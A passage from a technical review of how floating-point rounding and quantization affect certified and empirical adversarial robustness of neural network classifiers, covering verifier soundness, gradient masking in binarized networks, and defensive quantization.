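| 16-bit | 5 × 10^−4 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| 32-bit | 6 × 10^−8 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| 64-bit | 10^−16 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The radii roughly follow the rounding error of the format. In 32-bit format, they are at least 70,000 times smaller than the Euclidean radii usually certified for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141).

At those standard radii, Murray attacked every certified test image, looking for another 8-bit image that the 32-bit network put in a different class. The attack found none for any of the three networks. It could have missed some, but there is good reason to expect few. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors would have to exceed both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which L · ε overstates the true change in the margin. Most test images pass by far more than a 32-bit network's rounding error.

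That reassurance depends on the weights. Murray also changed the constants in the MNIST network to make its intermediate values huge while keeping its exact outputs nearly the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered networks for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, it refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%), and the true numbers of invalid certificates may be higher. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not account for rounding.

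### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

Using the Lipschitz constant of the floating-point network instead of the real-arithmetic one does not repair the certificate, because rounding can make that constant very large. For example, the function (x + 1) − 1 equals x in real arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 2^−24 gives 0, because 1 + 2^−24 lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down to 1. The next larger input, only 2^−47 away, rounds up and gives 2^−23. The output changes by about 17 million (2^24) times as much as the input.

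A floating-point format has finitely many numbers, so a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But multiplying a constant of 17 million by a radius of 0.3 gives a bound of 5 million on the change in a score, and no margin is that large. Jia and Rinard saw the same behaviour in a trained network. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the output fluctuated irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off.

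Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and accounts for rounding separately, which is the comparison of margin and deviation from the previous section with one more term. The certifier accepts a sample x if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − L · ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the floating-point network's margin at the sample x. Subtracting E_centre, the largest possible rounding error in that margin, gives a lower bound on the real-arithmetic margin at x. Subtracting L · ε extends the bound to every input in the ball. Subtracting E_ball, the largest rounding error anywhere in the ball, then gives a lower bound on the floating-point network's margin throughout the ball.

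In floating point, the error bounds grow from layer to layer much as they do in fixed point, but the error each layer adds depends on the size of the numbers. For a sum of n products, it is at most γ times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for results close to zero. Here γ = (1 + u)^n − 1, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. For the 784 inputs of an MNIST network, γ is about 0.005% in 32 bits and 47% in 16 bits. The certifier must therefore bound how large the values in each layer can get anywhere in the ball. It must also rule out overflow, since the error formula fails if a result exceeds the largest number in the format.

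### What floating-point soundness costs

The table gives the share of test samples that each network classifies correctly and Murray's certifier certifies. HIGGS is the tabular dataset of physics measurements mentioned earlier. The two EMNIST rows cover handwritten letters and digits, sorted into 62 classes in the first and 47 in the second. All the networks run in 32 bits.

| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding bound | Bound tightened by 64-bit measurements |
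|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The last column uses a second run of each network in 64 bits, which is practical for a developer before deployment. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit runs at the sample, plus the very small error bound of the 64-bit run, is a proven bound on the 32-bit error there. The certifier can also use the activation sizes from the 64-bit run instead of assuming the worst case. On CIFAR-10, this recovers more than half of the lost accuracy.

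CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large relative to the radius. The rounding error grows with the Euclidean length of the input, whereas the allowance L · ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has a length about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for an image in the 62-class EMNIST set. The two networks have the same hidden layers. The worst-case bound lowered the share of samples certified, whether correctly classified or not, by 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on EMNIST. Wider layers also increase the loss. On HIGGS, it rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points as the layers grew from 128 to 1,024 neurons.

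Most of the lost certificates were probably true. On the three networks that Murray attacked at these radii, no certificate proved false, so those networks lost certificates mainly because the method assumes the worst case for every rounding error. In 64 bits the method lost no certificates, and in 16 bits it certified no samples. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, but not the Python program that produced these figures.

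### When the precision or order is unknown

Murray's check works for a known number format. Szász and colleagues examine what a certificate guarantees when the verifier has no information about how the deployed network will compute. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact real-arithmetic output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain any output the deployed network may produce.

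Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness with interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after every operation they round the lower bound down and the upper bound up. Suppose a verifier adds 2^53, −2^53 and 1 in that order in 64-bit arithmetic. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only the correct sum, 1. Now suppose a device starts by adding 2^53 and 1. It rounds the result to 2^53, then adds −2^53 and outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

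Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is sound for the device if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and with the same precision and rounding rule. If the device may use any order, every number format has sums for which some order gives a result outside the verifier's interval. Adding the numbers in decreasing order, or in decreasing order of absolute value, doesn't reliably produce the smallest possible result, so a verifier can't pick one safe order in advance. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Their argument uses sums of constants, but it carries over to networks because every neuron computes a sum. On such sums, more refined verifiers that track linear relations between neurons reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

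The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on MNIST networks whose behaviour depended on the computing environment. One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a GPU processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it processed one at a time. Three cases depended on the order of additions. All ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest. None detected a case that depended on whether the arithmetic used 32-bit or 64-bit precision. The researchers attributed the four intermediate successes to luck, since those methods do not guarantee them.

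The team built these networks to mislead verifiers, and the hardest order-dependent case never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried. The result therefore matters most when certifying a network from an untrusted supplier. For a network trained in-house, Murray's search, which found no counterexamples, is more relevant, though it covers only three networks.

### Verifiers that account for floating point

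The simplest precaution is to claim a slightly smaller radius than the one verified, for instance 0.09999 instead of 0.1. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness, because how much smaller the radius must be depends on the network's weights. The certificates for Murray's altered networks failed at the full standard radius, which supports this warning.

Directed rounding accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT does this in a CPU-only mode that users can turn off for speed. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), this mode is sound with respect to real arithmetic. The developers' claim of soundness under floating-point rounding therefore applies to the verifier's computation, and a certificate still describes the real-arithmetic network.

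GPUPoly, which runs the DeepPoly method on graphics processors, is also designed to account for rounding in the deployed network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes how it widens every term of a sum to the next representable number, so that the result should hold for all rounding modes and orders of addition. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Szász and colleagues dispute that this widening is enough, proving that a zonotope-based verifier that uses the same technique can still miss the output produced by some order of addition.

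Murray's error formula covers every order of addition because it depends only on the number of terms and their absolute values. For the sum of 2^53, 1 and −2^53, it allows an error of about 6 around the exact value of 1, giving a range from about −5 to 7, which includes the 0 that some devices output. The range is wide whenever large numbers cancel. The formula also assumes standard floating-point operations, so it doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware routines. Murray found that TensorFlow departs from the standard by replacing extremely small 32-bit results with zero, and worked out slightly larger error terms to cover this.

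In Murray's comparison, the share of MNIST images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 97.09% to 90.46% in GPUPoly's 32-bit mode. On the four other image networks, it fell from between 41% and 74% to 0.02% or less. The main cause is that the 32-bit mode also does its own analysis in 32 bits and adds a safety allowance at every operation, and these allowances compound across the layers. The share did not fall in 64-bit mode, but those certificates apply only to networks that run in 64 bits.

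Mixed-integer linear programming could in principle give exact answers. An exact solver that takes fractions as inputs would avoid rounding, but Jia and Rinard expect it to be too slow. The bounds computed beforehand would also have to be exact, and the certificate would hold only for a network that runs without rounding, which no standard library offers. They think a solver that always rounds in the safe direction is more practical, as long as the verifier also models the inference routine on the device. FMIPVerify, a later tool, applies mixed-integer linear programming to floating-point networks. Murray notes that its developers tested it on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

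Another approach is to write the network as a C program and give it to a general software verifier that models how the processor rounds. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 programs with known correct verdicts, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying the code of the mathematical functions that the networks call improved the results only slightly.

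Floating-point networks can still be provably robust. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes identical predictions and that interval arithmetic can prove robust. The theorem assumes a fixed order of additions and guarantees only that such a network exists, so it doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

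### Larger errors, but a fixed result

Quantization introduces the same kind of rounding error, but a much larger one. A number between 1 and 2 changes by at most 2^−24 when rounded to 32-bit floating point, 2^−11 in 16-bit floating point and 2^−5 in Q4. The Q4 error is 64 times the 16-bit one and about half a million times the 32-bit one. If the radii of Murray's counterexamples kept growing in proportion to the rounding error, they would be 64 times the 16-bit radii in Q4, or roughly 0.03 to 0.6, a range that includes the standard radii. This is only a rough guide because fixed-point errors behave differently, but it is consistent with the MNIST experiment, in which 3% of the certificates failed in Q4.

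Jia and Rinard describe how an integer network can have a fixed result even on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of a step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, then each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the hardware's error stays below half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of additions. If both steps are 1/16, for example, the sums are multiples of 1/256, and rounding removes any error below 1/512.

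If a developer quantizes both the weights and the activations to integers, a verifier can model exactly the function the device computes, provided it knows the rounding rule and no sum overflows. This no longer holds if the developer quantizes only the weights and leaves the activations in 16-bit floating point, because the output can still depend on the order in which the hardware adds.

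## Do attacks find quantized networks easier or harder to fool?

Standard attacks often fool quantized networks less easily than full-precision ones, but most of this difference disappears under better attacks. Exact verifiers time out on networks with a few thousand neurons, so researchers test larger ones by attacking them. According to *Breaking TinyML* (2026), which covers neural networks on microcontrollers and other small devices, understanding is still limited because researchers attack quantized networks with methods built for ordinary ones.

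An attack searches the ball around a sample for a counterexample. If it finds one, running the network on that input confirms that the sample is not robust. If it finds none, the sample may be robust or the attack may have missed a counterexample. A network's accuracy under attack, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the attack, is therefore only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. One network can score higher than another because it is more robust or because that particular attack has more trouble finding its counterexamples.

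### How gradient attacks work

The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full radius ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

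A single-step attack works well if the loss changes almost linearly within the ball. An iterated attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves. PGD, BIM and IFGSM are examples. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) uses 20 steps of 2 grey levels within a radius of 8, so the search can change direction.

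Rounding activations makes their gradient zero almost everywhere, so these attacks get no direction in which to move the input. The Q2 neuron from the first section, for example, is flat except for a single jump from 0 to 0.25, so an attacker who uses the true gradient never moves the input. The straight-through estimator solves this by treating rounding as having a slope of 1 on the backward pass, as quantization-aware training does. For the Q2 neuron, it gives a slope of 0.25, the rounded weight. This is close to the real-arithmetic neuron's slope of 0.30, and it moves the input in the right direction.

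The estimated gradient can be wrong in a deep network, because it isn't the gradient of the function the device computes. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina warned of this for binarized networks, whose weights or activations take only the values −1 and 1. They instead searched for counterexamples with a mixed-integer linear program. This worked on MNIST but was too slow for large networks.

### Gradient masking and missed counterexamples

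Gradient masking means that a network looks robust only because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it, even though counterexamples still exist. The attacker can instead estimate the slope by changing the input slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs, but this doesn't always help. On the Q2 neuron, changes of 0.01 give a slope of 0 almost everywhere and 12.5 within 0.01 of the jump, and neither value reflects the function's overall trend.

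To measure how many counterexamples an attack misses, Giacobbe and colleagues ran an iterated attack adapted to quantized networks on the 244 MNIST images for which they had exact verdicts. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Network | Attackable images | Missed by the attack | Attackable images that the network classifies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 74 | 3 (1.2% of all images) | 9 |
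| 7 bits | 33 | 4 (1.6%) | 13 |
| 8 bits | 27 | 2 (0.8%) | 8 |
| 9 bits | 21 | 2 (0.8%) | 7 |
| 10 bits | 21 | 0 | 10 |
| Full precision | 21 | 0 | 8 |

At 7 bits, the attack missed 4 of the 33 attackable images, or 12%. "Attackable" probably includes images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which the attack can't miss. If so, all its misses are among the images in the last column, and its miss rate on those is higher than 12%. From 6 to 9 bits, it missed 11 of the 37 cases in that column.

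These counts come from a single small network, so the miss rate may not carry over to others. But the attack missed nothing on the full-precision network, so it made the low-bit networks look more robust by comparison. An attack-based study without a verifier can't detect this bias.

### Binarized networks that seemed robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa claimed in 2018 that binarized networks resist attacks. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre object that this evidence came only from MNIST and from networks with random rounding, which changes the gradient from one run to the next and can mislead an attack.

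Bernhard's team used quantization-aware training to produce 1- to 4-bit convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They rounded either the weights alone or both the weights and activations, and tried five attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1 bit, both | 2 bits, both | 4 bits, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
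| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| One gradient step | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| Iterated gradient | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA (no gradient) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO (no gradient) | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

The one-step attack, the iterated attack and SPSA could change each pixel by at most about 8 grey levels. Against the network with binary weights and activations, the iterated attack did no better than the one-step attack, which is suspicious because iteration normally helps a lot. SPSA, which estimates slopes by randomly changing all the pixels at once, cut the accuracy from 66% to 16%. So at least 50 points of the apparent robustness came from the failure of the gradient attacks.

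The remaining 16% may be real. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network, needed an average Euclidean change of 0.78 on this network and 0.58 on the full-precision one. But this network was also 10 percentage points less accurate before any attack.

ZOO changes one pixel at a time by a small amount and records the effect. It failed on every network with rounded activations and succeeded on every network with only rounded weights, as expected from the Q2 neuron. At 4 bits, ZOO left 73% of images correctly classified, while SPSA left none. A developer who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that the 4-bit network was very robust.

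### Scores that hide the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan found masking with a different cause. They binarized either the weights alone or both the weights and activations in every layer of several CIFAR-10 networks, then attacked the networks with a radius of 8 grey levels. Repeating the iterated attack from 20 random starting points removed only part of the apparent robustness.

| Network | No attack | Iterated attack | With 20 starting points | With rescaled scores |
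|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, both binary | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, both binary | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

They checked for masking before changing the attack. Giving the attack more steps did not make it more successful. Counterexamples computed on a full-precision network fooled the binarized networks more often than a direct attack did, which suggests masking, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one working from a substitute. Enlarging the radius showed no sign of masking, so a researcher who ran only that check would have missed the problem.

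This happens because the usual loss converts the network's scores into probabilities, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Weights of −1 and 1 can push the scores very far apart. If the correct class has a score of 120 and its only competitor has 0, the competitor's probability is about 8 × 10^−53. That is too small for 32-bit floating point and becomes zero, so the attack receives a gradient of exactly zero.

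Gupta and Ajanthan multiply the scores by a small constant before computing the loss. With a constant of 1/30, the scores in the example become 4 and 0, the correct class's probability becomes 0.982, and the gradient is usable again. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the rescaled network gives the same answer as the original on every input, and any counterexample for one is a counterexample for the other. They choose the constant by measuring how strongly the scores change with the input, while keeping the correct class's probability at or below 0.99. Another version picks a separate constant for each image, the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes.

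The rescaled attack reduced the accuracy of all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights to 0.00%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, none kept more than 3% accuracy at an attack radius of 4 grey levels.

Bernhard's networks with binary weights showed no gradient masking, although their weights were just as coarse. A likely reason is that Bernhard's team did not quantize the first and last layers, which may have kept the scores in a moderate range. The ImageNet networks that Gupta and Ajanthan tried fit this explanation, since they also kept their first and last layers in floating point and ordinary attacks fooled them completely. Whether a binarized network masks its gradients therefore seems to depend on details that the phrase "1-bit weights" leaves out.

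### Attacks from another bit-width

An attacker may have the full-precision model but not the quantized version on the device. Bernhard's team tested this case by computing counterexamples on one network and running them on another. The iterated attack cut the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 7%. On the same images, networks with weights and activations rounded to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits scored 64%, 32%, 38% and 26%. The full-precision network scored 88% on images computed on the fully binarized network, close to its clean accuracy of 89%.

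They give two explanations. Rounding can map a perturbed value and the original to the same step, which cancels the perturbation. The gradients of networks with different bit-widths were also nearly perpendicular, so a perturbation direction that harmed one network was close to neutral for another. Some of the difference may come from training, since they trained each network separately rather than rounding a single original.

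Resistance to transferred attacks is poor evidence that a quantized network is robust. Networks with only their weights rounded kept 27% to 33% accuracy on adversarial images transferred from another network, but only 6% to 8% under a direct iterated attack. The higher accuracy on transferred images protects a device only while the attacker cannot obtain or imitate its version of the network.

Rounding the input also makes attacks transfer less well. *TREND* (2020) reports that attacks transferred poorly to networks whose input images had only 1 or 2 bits per colour channel. With one bit, a small change to a pixel matters only if the pixel's value is close to the threshold between the two levels; otherwise rounding removes it. Transferred attacks still found counterexamples on these networks.

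Bernhard's team also combined the full-precision network and four quantized ones into an ensemble that answered only when enough of them agreed. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 13% of clean images and still let through 40% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks computed on the full-precision network. The team acknowledges that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model. Gupta and Ajanthan note that Tramèr and colleagues later broke a similar mixed-precision ensemble with a minor change to the attack's loss.

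### Networks for ImageNet

In the largest comparison, networks with fewer bits appeared more robust, the opposite of the trend in the exact MNIST results. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from full-precision ImageNet classifiers and used three methods of quantization-aware training to produce 2-, 4-, 6- and 8-bit versions. The table shows ResNet-50 quantized with LSQ, which learns the step size of the rounding. The last row counts an image only if it survived every attack, including attacks that use other measures of distance.

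| Test | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.83% | 76.99% | 77.36% | 77.54% | 76.63% |
| One gradient step | 60.08% | 55.20% | 50.77% | 49.02% | 45.57% |
| Iterated gradient | 48.25% | 37.78% | 30.90% | 27.99% | 25.28% |
| All attacks combined | 11.12% | 7.22% | 4.38% | 3.48% | 3.01% |

The trend is regular, but the choice of attack radius weakens it. The one-step and iterated attacks in the table used a radius of half a grey level, and an 8-bit image can change only by whole grey levels. On a device that receives ordinary image files, these attacks could not alter the image, so accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy and the 2-bit network would be the worst of the five. At the two larger radii that Xiao and colleagues tested, accuracy fell to almost zero for all the networks.

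The 2-bit network's advantage also shrank, from 23 points under the iterated attack to 8 under all attacks combined. LSQ networks did best against the one-step and iterated attacks but were more vulnerable than the others to AutoAttack, a stronger combination of methods. This pattern suggests gradient masking. With AutoAttack included, the most robust networks at a given bit-width came from PACT, a method that Xiao and colleagues describe as prone to vanishing gradients.

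AutoAttack doesn't rule out masking either. Gupta and Ajanthan tried two of its component attacks on the ResNet-18 network with binary weights and activations. The improved iterated attack left 6.32% accuracy and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 21.45%, but rescaling the scores reduced accuracy to 0.03%. The worst-case figures for ImageNet are similar in size to the accuracy that remained after those two attacks. Nobody has shown that masking explains the ImageNet figures, but a difference of a few points is too small to establish that low-bit networks are more robust.

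Ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and weather had the opposite effect. Under them, a 2-bit ResNet-18 averaged 23.30% accuracy and the full-precision one 32.78%. Much of the gap comes from the 2-bit network's lower clean accuracy, but that network also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy (62.61% against 53.87%). At 8 bits, the bit-width that most devices use, ResNet-18's accuracy under all attacks combined was 1.36% to 1.50%, practically the same as the 1.30% at full precision.

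### The most recent studies

*Breaking TinyML* also reports that Costa and colleagues found 8-bit networks on edge hardware more resistant to some state-of-the-art attacks than their full-precision counterparts. This experiment is closer to real use than most of the earlier ones because the networks ran on the devices themselves at a common bit-width. Costa's team tested attackers who could query the device without limit and see its confidence scores, and attackers who could see only the predicted class.

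Neither kind of attacker needs a gradient, so saturated gradients cannot explain the result. But rounding can also mislead a query attack, as it did with ZOO. If the device rounds its confidence scores to 8 bits, a small change to the image will often leave all of them unchanged, and the attacker learns nothing from the query. *Breaking TinyML* criticizes the study for applying existing attacks without considering weaknesses specific to the hardware. The result is useful evidence about attackers who can only send inputs to the device, but weak evidence about those who have extracted the model and can compute its gradients.

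*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) studies language models that write code. In one example, changing "python" to "Python" and adding "the" made the original models answer wrongly, while their quantized versions still answered correctly. The paper suggests that rounding acts as noise that keeps a model from relying on fragile features, and that discrete weights create thresholds that protect its behaviour from such changes.

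The threshold argument is wrong because rounding a network's weights does not round its inputs. A network with only its weights rounded responds to its inputs as smoothly as the original. The noise argument is more plausible, but a single example, such as the one-input network, shows only that quantization can remove a counterexample.

### Why the studies disagree

Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the inconsistent results to different pipelines. They found that the results depend on whether developers train the network for robustness, and at which stage of quantization they do so.

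Robust training matters because a network trained without it has almost no robustness for quantization to reduce. At a radius of 8 grey levels, strong attacks reduce the accuracy of both the full-precision CIFAR-10 network and its binarized versions to about 0%. A study of such networks can find a difference only at very small radii or with weak attacks.

Networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, keep enough accuracy under attack to be compared. Gupta and Ajanthan trained ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10, at full precision and with three methods for binarizing the weights. Under the strongest attack on each, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and the binarized ones 39.3%, 40.7% and 42.1%. Rescaling the scores lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points compared with the ordinary iterated attack, so masking is a less likely explanation here. The binarized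 networks were easier to fool by 5 to 8 points, though some of that gap may reflect their lower accuracy on clean images.

Rounding can also undo part of what robust training achieves. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, Song, Fallon and Li (2020) found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that using fewer weight bits reduced clean accuracy faster in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. They suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to resist attacks but doesn't make it tolerate rounding. Post-training quantization doesn't retrain the weights after rounding them. Quantization-aware training can include attacked images while it simulates the rounding, but as with the binarized networks above, this doesn't necessarily recover all the robustness.

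The choice between rounding weights and rounding activations explains another part of the disagreement. If rounding changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW and an attack changes its input from x to x + Δx, the layer's output changes by

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx.

The attack alone causes the first term, and rounding alone causes the second. Only the last term involves both, and Song, Fallon and Li drop it as negligible. Under that approximation, rounding the weights does not change how strongly the layer passes on an attack. Rounding shifts the output by the same amount with or without an attack, and that shift can still use up part of the margin.

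This fits the results for Bernhard's networks with only the weights quantized, which were about as easy to fool as the original. The effect of rounding activations has no such simple formula, because a rounding step can absorb or enlarge a small perturbation. Rounded activations also make finite differences fail and force gradient attacks to rely on the straight-through estimator. An activation-quantized network can therefore be harder to attack in one experiment and more vulnerable in another, as Lin, Gan and Han found when they compared such networks with their full-precision originals.

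## What is defensive quantization, and does it protect a certificate?

Defensive quantization is a way of training a quantized network so that small changes to the input don't grow as they pass through the layers. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) proposed it after finding that rounding made ordinary networks easier to fool. The method makes low-bit networks harder to attack, most convincingly when combined with adversarial training. It does not produce a certificate, and it can't preserve an existing one because it trains new weights.

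### Error amplification

Lin and colleagues studied two CIFAR-10 networks, VGG-16 and a 28-layer Wide ResNet, whose activations they rounded to between 1 and 5 bits. Accuracy on clean images stayed almost constant down to 4 bits. But under a one-step gradient attack with a radius of 8 grey levels, even 5-bit rounding lowered accuracy by 25.3 percentage points for VGG-16 and 9.2 for the Wide ResNet. They had expected the opposite, because rounding an image's pixels effectively removes small perturbations.

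To see why rounding hidden layers worked differently, they took 128 test images, computed attacked versions at radii from 1 to 8 grey levels, and recorded the first layer's activations for both. They measured the effect of an attack as a relative distance,

D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A holds the activations for the clean image, A′ those for the attacked image, and the bars denote Euclidean length. They then rounded both sets of activations to 3 bits and measured D again. Rounding reduced the distance at radii up to about 3 grey levels and increased it beyond that.

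A single activation shows both effects. These networks use ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6, so 3 bits give eight levels from 0 to 6, about 0.86 apart. An activation of 2.0 rounds to 1.71. If the attack raises it to 2.1, it still rounds to 1.71, and the perturbation disappears. If the attack raises it to 2.2, it rounds to 2.57, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 0.86.

The crossover point depends on where the activations lie. If they were spread evenly between levels, a shift d smaller than the step s would push a share d/s of them over a threshold, changing each of those by s. The average squared change would then be d·s, which is larger than d², so rounding would increase the distance even for tiny shifts. The reduction that Lin and colleagues measured probably comes from activations far from any threshold, such as the many that ReLU sets to 0. The value of 3 grey levels therefore need not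 hold for other layers or bit-widths.

A perturbation also grows as it passes through the network. In VGG-16, the relative distance between clean and perturbed activations increased from layer to layer, and faster with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification. A perturbation that is harmless at the input can become large enough in the deeper layers for rounding to enlarge it further.

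Ordinary training does little to prevent this growth. *In-Distribution Consistency Regularization Improves the Generalization of Quantization-Aware Training* (2024) gives estimated Lipschitz constants for the first layers of two small networks. The estimates were 5.95 on CIFAR-10 and 25.46 on CIFAR-100 for MobileNetV1, and 1.82 and 24.49 for MobileNetV2.

Other experiments have found the same crossover. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) tested 8- and 16-bit networks built for microcontrollers and found that rounding dampened small perturbations and could amplify larger ones. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) found that 2-bit and 4-bit ImageNet networks kept more accuracy than the full-precision network at small radii but lost it faster as the radius grew.

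Networks with fewer bits are not always easier to fool. Costa and Pinto found their 8-bit networks generally more robust than their 16-bit ones. In *ODG-Q*, Tao and Wong (2022) attacked undefended ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 gradient steps and a radius of 8. Accuracy under attack was 21.2% at full precision, 18.7% at 8 bits, 9.1% at 4, 17.8% at 3, 24.4% at 2 and 19.3% at 1. Amplification may explain the drop at 4 bits, but the recovery at 2 bits must have another cause, possibly that the attack works less well on coarsely quantized networks.

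### The training penalty

Defensive quantization aims to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to remove. The layers' Lipschitz constants multiply, as in the deviation bound, so a perturbation cannot grow if each constant is at most 1.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches inputs along its principal directions. Lin and colleagues considered it too slow to compute them throughout training, so they add a penalty to the training loss instead:

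L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖².

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and the sum runs over all weight matrices. I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a convolutional layer with c_out output channels, c_in input channels and k-by-k filters, the method first rearranges the weights into a matrix with c_out rows and c_in·k·k columns.

According to the paper's text, the rows of W should be orthogonal, which would mean WWᵀ = I, but its formula contains WᵀW, which concerns the columns. This doesn't affect training if the norm is the usual sum of squared entries, because the two versions of the penalty then differ only by a constant. Apart from that constant, both equal the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W, so the penalty pulls every singular value towards 1, raising small ones as well as lowering large ones.

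Residual networks need one more change because their blocks add the input to the output of a few layers, which can double a difference even if the layers don't enlarge it. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, using positive weights that add up to 1.

### Accuracy under a one-step attack

The table shows the Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with one-step attacks at a radius of 8 grey levels.

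| Training | Unquantized | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 94.8% | 42.0% | 84.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| β = 0.0003, attacked | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| β = 0.0006, attacked | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| β = 0.001, attacked | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

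Without any rounding, the penalty raises accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. When a network is trained with the strongest penalty, rounding its activations adds between 0.7 and 2.7 points. With the two weaker penalties, rounding raises accuracy at some bit-widths and lowers it by up to 2.5 points at others. The paper does not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, so the evidence that rounding itself acts as a defence is weak.

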